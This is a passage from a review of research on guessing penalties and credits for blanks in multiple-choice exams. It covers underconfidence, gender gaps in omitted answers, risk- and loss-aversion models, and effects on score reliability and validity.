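Arnold and colleagues used bias profiles to coach students at the University of Southampton through general-knowledge tests. In the first two experiments, the researchers worked out after each test how many answers a participant should have withheld. The participant then had to move answers between the two columns until they reached that number, without changing the answers themselves. Scores here are shares of the maximum, averaged over three tests:

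| Test | Penalty | Best share to withhold | Share withheld | Score from own choices | Score after feedback | Score from answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, 24 students | 1 | 12% | 32% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Two options, 48 students | 1 | 10% | 24% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Four options, 48 students | 1/3 | 9% | 27% | 0.55 | – | 0.59 |

Participants withheld far too many answers on every kind of test. Arnold and colleagues call this underconfidence, by which they mean only that participants omitted too much. In the two-option experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The 15 who provided enough data for this analysis had an average confidence of 57% in the answers they put under "guess". Across the whole experiment, 57% of the withheld answers were right.

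These participants seem to have judged about correctly how likely their doubtful answers were to be right, but they withheld them even though 50% confidence was enough to justify answering. Weighting losses a third more heavily than gains would be enough to explain this. The instructions might also explain it, because they told participants to use the "guess" column if they believed that they did not know the answer, and someone who is 57% sure could reasonably say they don't know.

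In both experiments with a penalty of 1, following the feedback gave higher scores than answering everything would have. Arnold and colleagues take this as evidence against the advice never to leave a blank. After the two-option participants had moved their better guesses out of the "guess" column, only 41% of the answers left there were right, below the 50% expected by chance. Participants as a whole got 76% right on the questions that at least one person still withheld, so the low figure seems to come from different people going wrong on different questions, rather than from trick questions.

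However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the strategy of answering everything, because the researchers calculated each participant's target from the same answers that they then rescored. Participants could withhold more answers if their doubtful ones happened to be wrong, and fewer if they happened to be right. The targets therefore depended on information that nobody has when sitting a real exam.

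The four-option experiment was closer to real conditions, because half of the participants applied a target from their first test to their second. Their scores rose, but did not differ significantly from what they would have got by answering everything. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the smaller penalty for wrong answers. Using a target from a different test may also have removed some of the advantage. Answering everything seems like reasonable advice for a student without a personal target under the standard penalty, since it would have raised the average score in this experiment from 0.55 to 0.59.

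Small changes in score can matter a lot when students compete for places. Across the three experiments, one student who followed the feedback while everyone else answered as before would have moved up by an average of 11 percentile points.

Experience with penalized exams did little to stop test-takers from omitting too many answers. The psychology students who withheld 25% of their answers should have withheld 10%, and the gap stayed almost constant over three exams, even though they got their marked papers back. They had some reason to withhold answers, because those exams gave a quarter-point bonus for right answers in the "guess" column. The Southampton participants in the first two experiments had no such bonus, and they were no closer to their best omission rate on the third test than on the first, despite feedback after each one.

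On a third test, without any guidance, participants who had carried a target over from one test to another withheld fewer answers than before, though still too many. Participants who had received no feedback did not change. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a target from a different test may have helped the first group see that they were too cautious in general, not just on the questions in front of them.

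## Which groups lose marks under guessing penalties

When one group of candidates is more cautious than another on average, a guessing penalty can make their scores differ even if both groups know the same amount. Most research on this question compares men with women.

### Two candidates with the same knowledge

Suppose Alex and Sam take a 50-question test with five options per question and the usual deduction of 1/4 point per error. Each knows 26 answers and can narrow each of the other 24 questions to three options. Alex guesses on all 24 and can expect 8 right answers and 16 wrong ones, a gain of 8 − 16/4 = 4 points. Sam leaves all 24 blank and gains nothing from them.

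| Rule and behavior | Alex | Sam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1/4, Sam leaves 24 blank | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| No penalty, Sam still leaves 24 blank | 34 | 26 | 8 |
| No penalty, both answer everything | 34 | 34 | 0 |

If a university admits everyone with at least 28 points, Alex has about a three-in-four chance of getting in and Sam has none.

When a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a candidate who leaves a question blank instead of guessing gives up an average of 1/6 of a point if three options remain and 3/8 if two remain. Well-informed candidates can rule out more options, so they lose more marks for the same number of blanks.

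Ben-Shakhar and Sinai (1991), in *Gender Differences in Multiple-Choice Tests*, expected formula scoring to help women relative to number-right scoring. If women leave more questions blank under either rule, men gain more from lucky guesses when only right answers count, and deducting marks for wrong answers removes some of that gain. They studied Israeli ninth graders taking aptitude tests for high school placement and applicants to Israeli universities. Female candidates omitted more questions on most of the tests, even when the instructions were permissive about guessing. Correcting the scores for guessing reduced the male advantage only slightly, and they concluded that guessing accounted for a small part of it.

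They apply their correction to a fixed set of answers, but announcing a penalty also changes how candidates answer. If the announcement increases omissions more among women than among men, it can hurt women even though the deduction itself favors them.

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, ran an experiment with 406 men and women in the Boston area. They answered practice questions for the SAT II history tests, which American students took for college admission, and Baldiga varied whether a wrong answer lost points. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge of the material or confidence. Participants who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge. Stronger reminders that they were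 being evaluated did not change the gap between men and women.

### A mathematics contest in Madrid

Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied the question on a much larger scale in an annual mathematics contest for pupils aged 10 to 17 in the Madrid region. They persuaded the organizers to use two scoring rules in the same test. Throughout the test, a right answer earned 5 points and a wrong one earned nothing. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions and 1 point on the last 12. That is an abstention reward of 1/5, so with five options a blind guess earns the same on average as a blank, as it does under the standard penalty.

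Over three years, Iriberri and Rey-Biel collected 9,906 tests, two-thirds of them from boys. On the first 13 questions, where a blank earned nothing, 80% of boys and 74% of girls answered every question. On the last 12, which rewarded blanks, boys left an average of 4.51 questions blank and girls 5.40. In standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants vary, girls omitted 0.17 more than boys on the first part, and the reward for blanks widened the gap by another 0.14.

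The effect on results was smaller. Girls had slightly better school marks in mathematics, but they scored 0.21 standard deviations below boys on the first part and ranked about 51 places lower. The reward for blanks widened these gaps by 0.05 standard deviations and about 10 places. The gap in raw points did not grow. It was 3.00 out of 65 on the first part and 2.63 out of 60 on the second.

A modest effect is to be expected. Girls left 0.89 more questions blank than boys on the second part. If they would have answered a third of those questions correctly, each blank lowered their score by two-thirds of a point on average, or about 0.6 points in total.

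The questions with a reward always came last, but fatigue among girls does not seem to explain the result. Iriberri and Rey-Biel looked at the contests of 2013 to 2015, which used one rule throughout, and found no sign that girls fell behind in the second half. Confusion about the rules did not explain the result either, since the effect of the reward on the gap in omissions rose to 0.33 standard deviations when the researchers kept only participants who had left no blanks on the first part.

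Strong contestants accounted for most of the difference. The reward widened the gap in omissions by 0.26 standard deviations among contestants with above-average scores, but had no significant effect among weaker ones. The effect also seemed to grow with age, from 0.02 standard deviations at 10 and 11 to 0.24 at 16 and 17, though the evidence for this is weak.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute most of the gap to girls' greater aversion to risk, rather than to lower confidence. This is hard to accept in full because of how they measured risk aversion. They asked participants how sure they had needed to be before answering when a blank was worth a point, which is close to asking how many questions they had left blank. In Baldiga's experiment, differences in risk attitudes explained less than half of the gap. So although women often omit more questions, the reason is less certain.

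### Exams that decide careers

People may behave differently when a university place is at stake than in a contest for prizes. In *Gender differences in behaviour under competitive pressure*, Pekkarinen (2015) studied entrance exams that deducted points for errors at Finnish universities that teach economics and business. Among applicants who began with the same number of points from their high-school results, women did worse in the exam, omitted more questions and were less likely to get in than men.

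Those results alone could mean that the women knew less about the subject. Pekkarinen therefore used the Rasch model, which predicts a person's chance of answering a question correctly from their ability and the question's difficulty. From these predictions he worked out how many questions each applicant should have answered to have the best chance of admission. This target accounts for an applicant comfortably above the cutoff having less reason to guess than one below it. Women missed their targets by more than men did because they omitted too many questions.

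Chile stopped deducting marks for wrong answers on its national university entrance test in 2014. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, compared results before and after the change. Removing the penalty reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gender gaps in scores, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. A comparison between years can pick up other changes in the test or the candidates, but the penalty's removal is the obvious explanation for the fall in skipping. Baldiga had found the same pattern under random assignment.

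Díez-Rituerto and colleagues studied a Spanish exam for medical residency posts that kept its guessing penalty but offered fewer options per question from 2015, making guesses more likely to succeed. According to Women in Academia Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024), candidates answered nine more questions each than the year before. Men and women omitted about the same number on average, but women skipped more questions than men in the top half of candidates and fewer in the bottom fifth.

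The effect is concentrated at the top of the score range in Madrid, in Chile and among Spanish doctors. This matters for selection because places go to high scorers, and their blanks tend to lose more marks than other candidates' blanks. An average over all candidates can hide this pattern completely.

### Evidence that the harm is small

Researchers agree more about omissions than about harm. In *Hit or miss?* (2022), Akyol, Key and Krishna estimated the harm for candidates in the Turkish university entrance exam. They had only total scores, not individual answers, so they inferred skipping from the pattern of scores. On a 40-question test that deducts 1/4 of a point per error, a candidate who leaves no blanks can score only 40, 38.75, 37.5 and so on, in steps of 1.25. A candidate with one blank can score only 39, 37.75, 36.5 and so on. If scores cluster at the first set of values, many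 candidates must be answering every question.

The three economists built a structural model, a set of equations for how a candidate decides whether to answer, and fitted it to these patterns. This let them estimate how scores would change if candidates had different attitudes to risk. They found that attitudes differed by gender and ability, and that risk aversion lowered the scores of women and other cautious candidates. But the effect was small, and they judged the resulting gender bias in the exam minimal. In an earlier version of the work, they used this result to argue for keeping the penalty.

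That conclusion depends on how the model represents candidates' decisions, whereas Coffman and Klinowski observed a real change of rules. The two findings are still compatible, because the Chilean gains were mainly among strong candidates and in some subjects.

The gender gap in skipped questions varies considerably by subject. In *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, Saygin and Atwater (2021) also used data from the Turkish exam, in which candidates choose a track that affects how much each section counts. Women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track, but not in the others. Within the quantitative track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk among women would not produce this reversal, so part of the difference must come from how candidates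 see themselves in a subject or how well they know it.

In a small Finnish study, *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, Riukula (2023) analyzed the microeconomics exams of 401 undergraduates, 139 of them women. Each exam combined multiple-choice questions, which carried a penalty, with open-ended ones, which didn't, so the study separates knowledge from behavior more cleanly than most. A right choice earned 2 or 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, so answering raised a student's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 33% or 25%, respectively. A blind guess among the five options lost points on average.

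Among students with similar marks on the first midterm, women omitted about 0.6 more questions than men on the second (0.35 standard deviations). They also earned about 1.7 fewer points on the multiple-choice part, a difference just short of statistical significance. On the open-ended questions, some of which required similar calculations, women did as well as men. The extra omissions seem to reflect behavior rather than weaker knowledge of economics. They had little effect on women's total marks, which did not differ significantly from men's.

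Funk and Perrone (2016) found that penalties did not harm women in a large Spanish microeconomics class, where only some questions carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that Funk and Perrone attributed this lack of harm to the women's higher average ability. Such results may be underrepresented in print because, Riukula warns, journals are more likely to publish studies that find a gender gap than studies that don't.

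Together, the studies suggest that penalties often make women omit more questions than men, especially in mathematics and among strong candidates. This usually lowers women's scores by a small fraction of a standard deviation, and in some groups it does not lower them at all.

### What exam bodies did

The College Board, which runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in the United States, stopped deducting a quarter of a point per wrong answer on AP exams in 2011 and on the SAT in 2016. It said the new SAT rule was simpler and would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. Chile dropped its penalty between those years. The GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and the American medical licensing exam also give wrong answers and blanks the same score, according to Iriberri and Rey-Biel.

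Other large exams kept the deduction. Spain's medical residency exam still had one when Iriberri and Rey-Biel wrote in 2019, and a VoxEU column by Akyol and colleagues lists the Turkish and Finnish university entrance exams among those with penalties. The usual argument for a penalty is that lucky guesses add noise to scores, which makes it harder to pick the best candidates. Whether penalties make scores more accurate is a separate question from whether they are fair.

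Researchers with similar findings make opposite recommendations. Díez-Rituerto and colleagues saw little average difference between men and women but still suggest reducing or abolishing penalties, while Akyol and colleagues found small effects and favored keeping them. They differ over how much unfairness to accept in return for less noise. Iriberri and Rey-Biel take the strictest view, that a gender-neutral rule must score wrong and blank answers the same.

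Even number-right scoring is neutral only if everyone answers every question. In the Madrid contest, a fifth of boys and a quarter of girls left at least one blank on questions where a blank could earn them nothing. Such candidates lose more per blank under number-right scoring than they would under a penalty rule, so examiners who drop a penalty also need to persuade candidates to answer everything.

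The case against penalties does not depend on gender. Even if men and women omitted the same number of questions, Sam would still score four points less than Alex, and a university that saw only the totals would conclude that Sam knew less. A score under a penalty measures willingness to answer as well as knowledge, which is a problem for an examiner who wants to measure only knowledge. A developer trying to reduce hallucinations has reason to measure a model's willingness to answer, but would need to report it separately from the model's knowledge.

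## Giving credit for a blank instead of deducting for an error

Traub, Hambleton and Singh presented the best-known scheme for rewarding blanks in 1969, when they studied promised rewards and threatened penalties on a vocabulary test. A wrong answer scores zero, and a blank on a question with k choices earns 1/k of a point, the same as the average score from a blind guess.

Since the credit is also the correctness threshold, an examiner who wants candidates to leave blanks even when they have some partial knowledge can pay more than 1/k. On an exam with 40 questions, different credits work out like this:

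| Credit per blank | Confidence needed to answer | Equivalent penalty per error | Score for a blank paper | Pass mark equivalent to 20 under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1/5 (1/k for five options) | 20% | 1/4 | 8 | 24 |
| 1/4 (1/k for four options) | 25% | 1/3 | 10 | 25 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 3/4 | 75% | 3 | 30 | 35 |

The best credit for a blank may depend on the length of the test. Direr, in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*, looks for the marks that bring scores closest to candidates' abilities, assuming that candidates are loss-averse. He finds that a blank should earn points on a short test but lose points on a long one. Lucky and unlucky guesses tend to even out over many questions, so an examiner with a long test has less reason to reward candidates for not guessing.

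### Free marks for a blank paper

With a credit of 1/2, a candidate who writes nothing scores 20 out of 40, which would pass an exam with a pass mark of 50%. Under the equivalent penalty of 1, the same paper scores 0. The credit looks more generous because its scale starts higher. A paper with every answer wrong scores 0 under the credit and −40 under the penalty, so the blank paper is halfway between the worst and best possible scores under both rules.

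*Penalties in multiple-choice and true-false questions* makes the related point that changing the penalty for errors affects only the reward for unanswered questions. On 40 four-option questions without a penalty, blind guessing averages 10 points, a quarter of the way from the worst score to the best. A penalty of 1/3 lowers that average to 0 and the worst score to −13⅓, so the blind guesser is still a quarter of the way up. A student who narrows every question to two options and then guesses averages halfway up the scale with or without the penalty. Only a blank paper changes position, rising from the bottom of the scale to the blind guesser's level.

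The free marks cause trouble if an examiner replaces a penalty with a credit without raising the pass mark. Suppose a student knows 14 of the 40 answers and leaves the other 26 blank. They score 14 under the penalty of 1/3 and 20.5 under the credit of 1/4. With a pass mark of 20, the new rule turns a clear fail into a pass. To keep the old standard, the examiner has to raise the pass mark to 25. In general, a pass mark of m on a test with N questions becomes (1 − t)m + tN, where t is the credit.

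Giving marks for blanks is harmless if only the ranking matters. Until 2015, the Madrid mathematics contest studied by Iriberri and Rey-Biel gave 1 point for a blank and 5 for a correct answer on all 25 questions. A blank paper therefore earned 25 points out of 125 but won nothing, because the organizers gave prizes only to the top three contestants at each level and diplomas only to the top 5%.

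### Experiments with promised credit and threatened deductions

In 1972 Traub and Hambleton compared number-right scoring, the usual deduction and the 1/k credit by giving each set of instructions to a different group. The credit led to more blanks than the deduction did, but scores on a test of mathematical reasoning were most reliable under number-right scoring.

The researchers told the penalty group to try every question, guessing when necessary, but discouraged the credit group from guessing. This advice alone might have produced the credit group's extra blanks, just as the warning against guessing reduced the number of questions that students attempted at Annapolis. The result therefore does not show that people respond more strongly to a reward than to a penalty of the same size.

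*The Effect of Instructions on Multiple-Choice Test Scores* describes a later experiment with a fourth condition. The researchers randomly assigned about 240 participants to number-right scoring, a deduction that canceled the expected gain from random guessing, a small reward for blanks, or a deduction larger than random guessing would justify. Each participant took two computerized tests. The researchers predicted that discouraging guessing more strongly would lead to more blanks and fewer answers, both right and wrong, and the results mostly matched this prediction.

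The researchers had also expected reliability to improve as guessing decreased, but it did not. They still had educational misgivings about telling students to guess. An examiner might reasonably prefer students to admit that they don't know something, but that is a different argument from saying that scores become more accurate.

### When a credit and a penalty lead to the same decisions

Specialists in testing have treated matching rules, such as a penalty of 1/3 for an error and a credit of 1/4 for a blank, as equivalent, although experiments have not always supported this. In *Do students behave rationally in multiple-choice tests?*, Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2005) modeled how students decide whether to answer and showed that the rules are equivalent only for risk-neutral students, who value every extra point equally and so care only about their average score. Risk-averse students value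 each extra point a little less than the one before.

Guessing is a larger gamble under the penalty, where a right answer and a wrong one differ by 4/3 of a point, than under the credit, where they differ by 1 point. A risk-averse student dislikes the larger gamble more, so Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that the model predicts more blanks under penalties than under rewards. They infer that the gender gap they found in Madrid came from the credit, the milder of the two rules.

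A standard formula for risk aversion shows the size of the effect. Suppose a student values a score of x points at −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion to risk. With this formula, the decision on one question doesn't depend on the points from other questions. The student should answer when p is above these thresholds:

Under a penalty of L: (e^(aL) − 1)/(e^(aL) − e^(−a))

Under a credit of t: (1 − e^(−at))/(1 − e^(−a))

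Both thresholds approach 25% for a four-option question as *a* approaches zero. With *a* = 0.7, they are 34.3% under the penalty and 31.9% under the credit. A student who has ruled out one option has a 33.3% chance of being right, so would leave the question blank under the penalty but answer it under the credit. The gap is small, and a student with a 40% chance would answer under both.

Espinosa and Gardeazabal also showed that examiners can modify the two rules, crediting blanks and penalizing errors, so that they are equivalent even for risk-averse students. One way is to give every answer sheet the same total under both. For four-option questions, the examiner starts each candidate at −1/3 of a point per question, then adds 4/3 for a right answer, 1/3 for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer. A right answer is then worth 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −1/3, as under the penalty.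 A student who cares only about the total has no reason to answer differently under the two rules, however much they dislike risk.

In a field experiment, Espinosa and Gardeazabal analyzed students' decisions on multiple-choice exams. They concluded that the differences between scoring rules came from risk aversion, as their model predicted. The number of blanks also depended on the students' knowledge and gender.

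This kind of risk aversion does not require a special feeling about losses. A computer program would show the same difference between the rules if its designers gave it a goal in which each extra point counted for less than the one before. A program that maximized its average score would treat the rules alike.

### Losses that exist only in the wording

Loss aversion works differently, because it depends on what a person counts as a loss. A candidate may see a deduction as a loss but a missed credit as only a failure to gain. Burgos (2004), in *Guessing and gambling*, used prospect theory to look for a rule that would make answering attractive to a typical person with partial knowledge and unattractive to one with none. The rule he arrived at was very close to the 1/k credit from 1969.

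The values that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who devised prospect theory, estimated in 1992 show why. In their model, a typical person weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and also misjudges probabilities in a regular way. Applied to a four-option question, it gives these differences between the value of answering and the value of leaving a blank:

| Options remaining | Penalty of 1/3 | Credit of 1/4 |
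|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| 3 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.005 |

Under the penalty, this person leaves the question blank unless they have ruled out two options. Under the credit, they answer once they have ruled out one, and they only slightly prefer a blank when they have ruled out none.

The calculation assumes that the person counts the credit as a gain from zero. Someone who thinks of the quarter-point as already theirs would see a wrong answer as losing it. With three options remaining, answering would then be worth about 0.11 less to them than leaving a blank, and the advantage of the credit would disappear.

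Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the wording matters. In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, the description of the scoring rule changed how certain participants said they would need to be before answering, but the tests were hypothetical. *To answer or not to answer?* reports an experiment in a real exam at the University of Warsaw, where only half of the students faced explicit penalty points for wrong answers. Loss aversion should have made those students answer fewer questions, but the wording made no difference.

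Wagner (2016), in *Seeking Risk or Answering Smart?*, randomly assigned 1,377 elementary school pupils to three versions of a test. The traditional version described points as gains, another described them as losses, and the third described them as gains on a scale that started lower. Pupils given either of the other two versions answered significantly more questions correctly than those given the traditional one. Pupils can get more answers right by thinking harder as well as by leaving fewer blanks, so this result is weak evidence about their willingness to gamble.

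Students in the same class may also respond differently in ways that an average doesn't show. Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2020), in *The Gender-bias Effect of Test Scoring and Framing*, found that gender differences depended strongly on how examiners framed the scoring rule. The Warsaw result is still the most direct evidence here on whether explicit penalties make students leave more blanks in a real exam, and it gives little support to the idea that renaming a penalty would lead students to leave fewer blanks on average. The wording wouldn't affect a program that simply added up points, but a language model may not behave like one.

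### Candidates near a pass mark

A pass mark changes the best decision even for a candidate who does not fear losses and understands the odds. *Students as rational actors in multiple-choice tests* considers an idle student who wants only to pass and answers at random. On a 20-question test with four options per question and a pass mark of 10, this student's chance of passing is about 1 in 72 under number-right scoring. With a penalty of 1/3 per wrong answer, it falls to about 1 in 5,400. The penalty reduces the student's average score to zero, but a blank paper cannot pass, so the student should still guess.

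Candidates closer to the line face a more serious choice. The next table shows four candidates on a 40-question test with four options each, a penalty of 1/3 and a pass mark of 20:

| Answers known | Knowledge of the other questions | Chance of passing with the rest blank | Chance of passing after answering everything | Average points gained by answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | One option ruled out on each | 100% | 99.8% | 1.8 |
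| 20 | One option ruled out on each | 100% | 85% | 2.2 |
| 18 | One option ruled out on each | 0% | 64% | 2.4 |
| 18 | None | 0% | 30% | 0 |

The candidate who knows 20 answers would raise their average score by more than two points by answering everything, but would also take a 15% risk of failing an exam they would otherwise pass. The candidates who know 18 would fail without guessing, so guessing can't hurt their result. One of them should answer 22 questions blindly, even though this doesn't raise their average score.

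A harsher penalty can make such a candidate take gambles that lose points on average. With a penalty of 1, each guess among three options loses a third of a point on average. A candidate who knows 18 answers should still guess on two more questions, because they have a one in nine chance of getting both right and are certain to fail if they don't guess.

Replacing the penalty with a credit changes none of these decisions, as long as the examiner also adjusts the pass mark. With a credit of 1/4 and a pass mark of 25, all four candidates have the same chances as before. A program that maximized its chance of passing would also make the same choices. One that maximized its average score would answer every question in the first three cases regardless of the pass mark, even if doing so risked a certain pass.

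Real candidates don't know exactly how many of their answers are right, so they shift from caution to gambling less abruptly than in the table. Still, examiners who see two papers with different numbers of blanks cannot assume that the candidates differ in temperament, because one may have left blanks to protect a pass while the other guessed to reach one. Prizes have a similar effect. In the Madrid contest, a contestant just short of the top 5% had good reason to guess rather than take the certain point for a blank, while one just inside it had good reason to take the point.

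## Whether penalties make exam scores more accurate

Examiners who keep a guessing penalty usually say it takes luck out of the scores. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, treat reliability as the relative consistency of scores, so a reliable exam would rank candidates in much the same order if they took a second version. Validity is how well the scores reflect what the exam is supposed to measure. An exam can be reliable without being valid, for example if bold candidates consistently outscore cautious ones who know just as much.

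### How luck gets into a score

Suppose one student knows 22 answers on a 40-question test with four options per question, another knows 20, and both guess blindly on the rest. The first can expect 26.5 right answers and the second 25, but the weaker student has about a 23% chance of getting more right. If both left the questions they didn't know blank, the stronger student would always score higher.

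Deducting marks doesn't help if both students still answer everything. With no blanks, the number of wrong answers is W = N − R, where N is the number of questions, and the formula score becomes

R − (N − R)/(k − 1) = (kR − N)/(k − 1)

On this test, that score is (4R − 40)/3, so 25 right answers earn 20 points and 28 earn 24. The penalty widens every gap between students' scores by a third, including the gaps due to luck. It can reduce the effect of luck only if it leads students to leave questions blank when they would otherwise have guessed.

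Frary points out that the same equation links a candidate's average scores under the two rules even if they leave blanks, as long as they skip only questions on which they would be guessing blindly. A student who knows 20 answers and nothing about the other 20 averages 25 under number-right scoring by guessing, and 20 under the penalty whether they guess or not. Apart from luck, the examiner therefore learns the same thing about such candidates under either rule.

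### Lord's assumption about blanks

Frederic Lord argued for formula scoring in a 1975 journal article. In an earlier version, *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974), he called the old assumption that candidates either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". His argument allows for partial knowledge. It assumes only that candidates would have guessed completely at random on the questions they omit under a penalty if there had been no penalty.

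If the G blanks on a penalized answer sheet are filled in at random, the score stays the same on average. The new answers contain no information about what the candidate knows, but they add luck to the score, with a variance of G/(k − 1), where k is the number of options per question. Since the sheet now has no blanks, its formula score is the number-right score on another scale. A number-right score is therefore a formula score with extra noise. For 20 blanks, the standard deviation of that noise is 4.5 points on a true-false test, 2.6 with four options and 2.2 with five.

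In *Formula Scoring and Validity*, Lord (1962) had already studied how much this noise matters in a restricted case. He found that abandoning formula scoring usually reduced validity, as measured by correlations, only slightly. The reduction could look larger when expressed as the number of questions an examiner could save by keeping the formula.

The argument weakens if candidates leave blanks where they would have done better than chance, as many do. According to Frary, Rowley and Traub observed in 1977 that even a few candidates who wrongly thought they knew nothing would make the scores less valid, because the scores would partly measure that misjudgment. But such a blank still keeps some luck out of the score, so the examiner has to compare the points it loses with the noise it prevents:

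| Options | Chance of being right if answered | Average points lost by leaving 20 blanks | Standard deviation from answering all 20 | Blanks at which the loss equals the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 4.5 | Never |
| 2 | 55% | 2.0 | 4.4 | 99 |
| 4 | 25% | 0 | 2.6 | Never |
| 4 | 33% | 2.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 4 | 50% | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4 |

The expected loss from leaving questions blank grows in proportion to the number of blanks, while the noise from guessing on them would grow only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A student who can rule out one of four options can leave up to 32 such questions blank before the loss exceeds the noise. If the student can rule out two options, the limit is four questions. These losses distort a ranking only when students with the same knowledge leave different numbers of blanks.

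### Contradictory results from ordinary exams

In his 1952 survey, Freeman found that the experiments on reliability and validity supported no broad generalization. A comprehensive review by Diamond and Evans in 1973 did not settle the matter; Frary summarizes it as a wide range of seemingly contradictory results from studies with various methodological faults. *Random Guessing, Correction for Guessing, and Reliability of Multiple-Choice Test Scores* (*The Journal of Experimental Education*, 1977) offers explanations for why reliability often fell when examiners gave correction-for-guessing instructions, contrary to Lord's prediction.

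Frary concluded that the benefits and harms of penalties were generally minimal. A penalty achieves little if few candidates are completely ignorant of many questions, or if such candidates guess despite being advised not to. In his 1982 simulation of moderately difficult tests with enough time to finish, formula scoring had no discernible advantage in reliability or validity.

These explanations are a reason to look at exams on which many candidates know nothing about many of the questions and readily say so. Medical schools have run such exams for decades.

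### "Don't know" answers in medical exams

The Maastricht University study, in which students went back and replaced their "don't know" answers on true-false tests, comes close to testing Lord's argument directly. *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* reports reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.74 for the two tests under formula scoring, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Both fell to 0.66 after the students replaced their "don't know" answers.

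The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliability changes with the length of a test. By that formula, the number-right versions would have needed about 32% and 47% more questions to close the gap. The advantage shrank when the researchers counted only questions close to the core of the course, where reliabilities were 0.81 against 0.77 and 0.75 against 0.70. Students presumably had less need to guess on those questions.

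"Don't know" has a larger role in progress tests, because students of all years take the same test, set at the level expected at the end of their training, and beginners cannot answer much of it. In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) studied 337 Dutch radiology residents who took a 200-question true-false test. On one half, residents could answer "don't know" and lost a point for each wrong answer. The other half had neither the option nor the penalty. Randomly chosen groups had the penalty on opposite halves. Average reliability was 0.74 with the penalty and 0.62 without it. The penalized half was more reliable in nine of ten comparisons, and the other half would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to match it.

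This experiment probably overstates the benefit somewhat. All the residents took the penalized half first, so tiredness or an unfamiliar rule could have made their later answers less consistent. Leaving blanks can also raise reliability, because cautious residents do it throughout the test. Ravesloot and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing residents with similar training. Scores on the unpenalized half explained 27% of the variation in penalized scores, and use of "don't know" explained a further 8%, which they attribute to differences in caution. Some of that 8% may instead reflect differences in knowledge, since the unpenalized half measured knowledge imperfectly.

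*Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) reported the opposite result with 298 Dutch medical students. Each student took two 100-question tests, one under each rule, and the two groups used the rules in opposite orders. Reliability was 0.80 and 0.82 under number-right scoring, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 under formula scoring.

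Several choices in the study favored number-right scoring. The researchers left out first-year students and very hard questions, which removed much of the ignorance that makes a penalty useful. Before calculating reliability, they also dropped questions that behaved oddly, such as those where students who answered wrongly had more ability than those who answered correctly. This removed 16 and 20 questions from the penalized tests but only six from each test without a penalty. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the difference in length accounts for roughly a third of the gap in reliability on the first test and half on the second. Their statistical model also coded a right answer as 5, "don't know" as 4 and a wrong answer as 3, 2 or 1, so the reported reliabilities are not those of the marks students would have received.

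In 2022, Dutch medical schools replaced their progress test, which penalized wrong answers, with an adaptive one that chooses each question based on the student's previous answers and has no "don't know" option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, bears on validity because it compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both tests. Among students with the same old score, those who had left more blanks tended to do better on the new test, which suggests that the old scores measured more than knowledge. For first-years, leaving one standard deviation more blanks was associated with a new score 0.47 standard deviations higher. By the fifth year, the difference had fallen to 0.22.

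The cautious students evidently knew things that the penalized test had not measured, and this was most common among beginners. A penalty should also prevent the most random guessing among beginners, so its main benefit and main harm fall on the same students. Van Wijk and colleagues also sorted students into clusters and found the opposite pattern in most fifth-year clusters. That result is harder to interpret because they formed the clusters partly from the scores they were trying to explain.

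### Simulations of the best penalty

Experiments compare only a few rules at a time, but simulations can try many penalties on candidates whose true knowledge the researcher has set. Espinosa and Gardeazabal, the economists who compared penalties and credits in a field experiment, published the best-known simulations in 2010. The working paper, *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* (Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal, 2007), uses item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model. The simulated students then answer the questions that it is in their interest to answer.

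They found that the best penalty was relatively high. It lowered the scores of risk-averse students, but this bias was small compared with the measurement error the penalty prevented. The result held whether students had partial knowledge or either knew an answer or didn't. It also held when a pass mark and a link between risk aversion and knowledge were added.

A high penalty makes sense in this model because students know their odds and act on them. It leads them to leave blank the questions they are least sure of, which they would answer under the standard penalty. The result depends on students judging their chances well, responding sensibly to the size of the penalty, and not differing too much in their dislike of risk.

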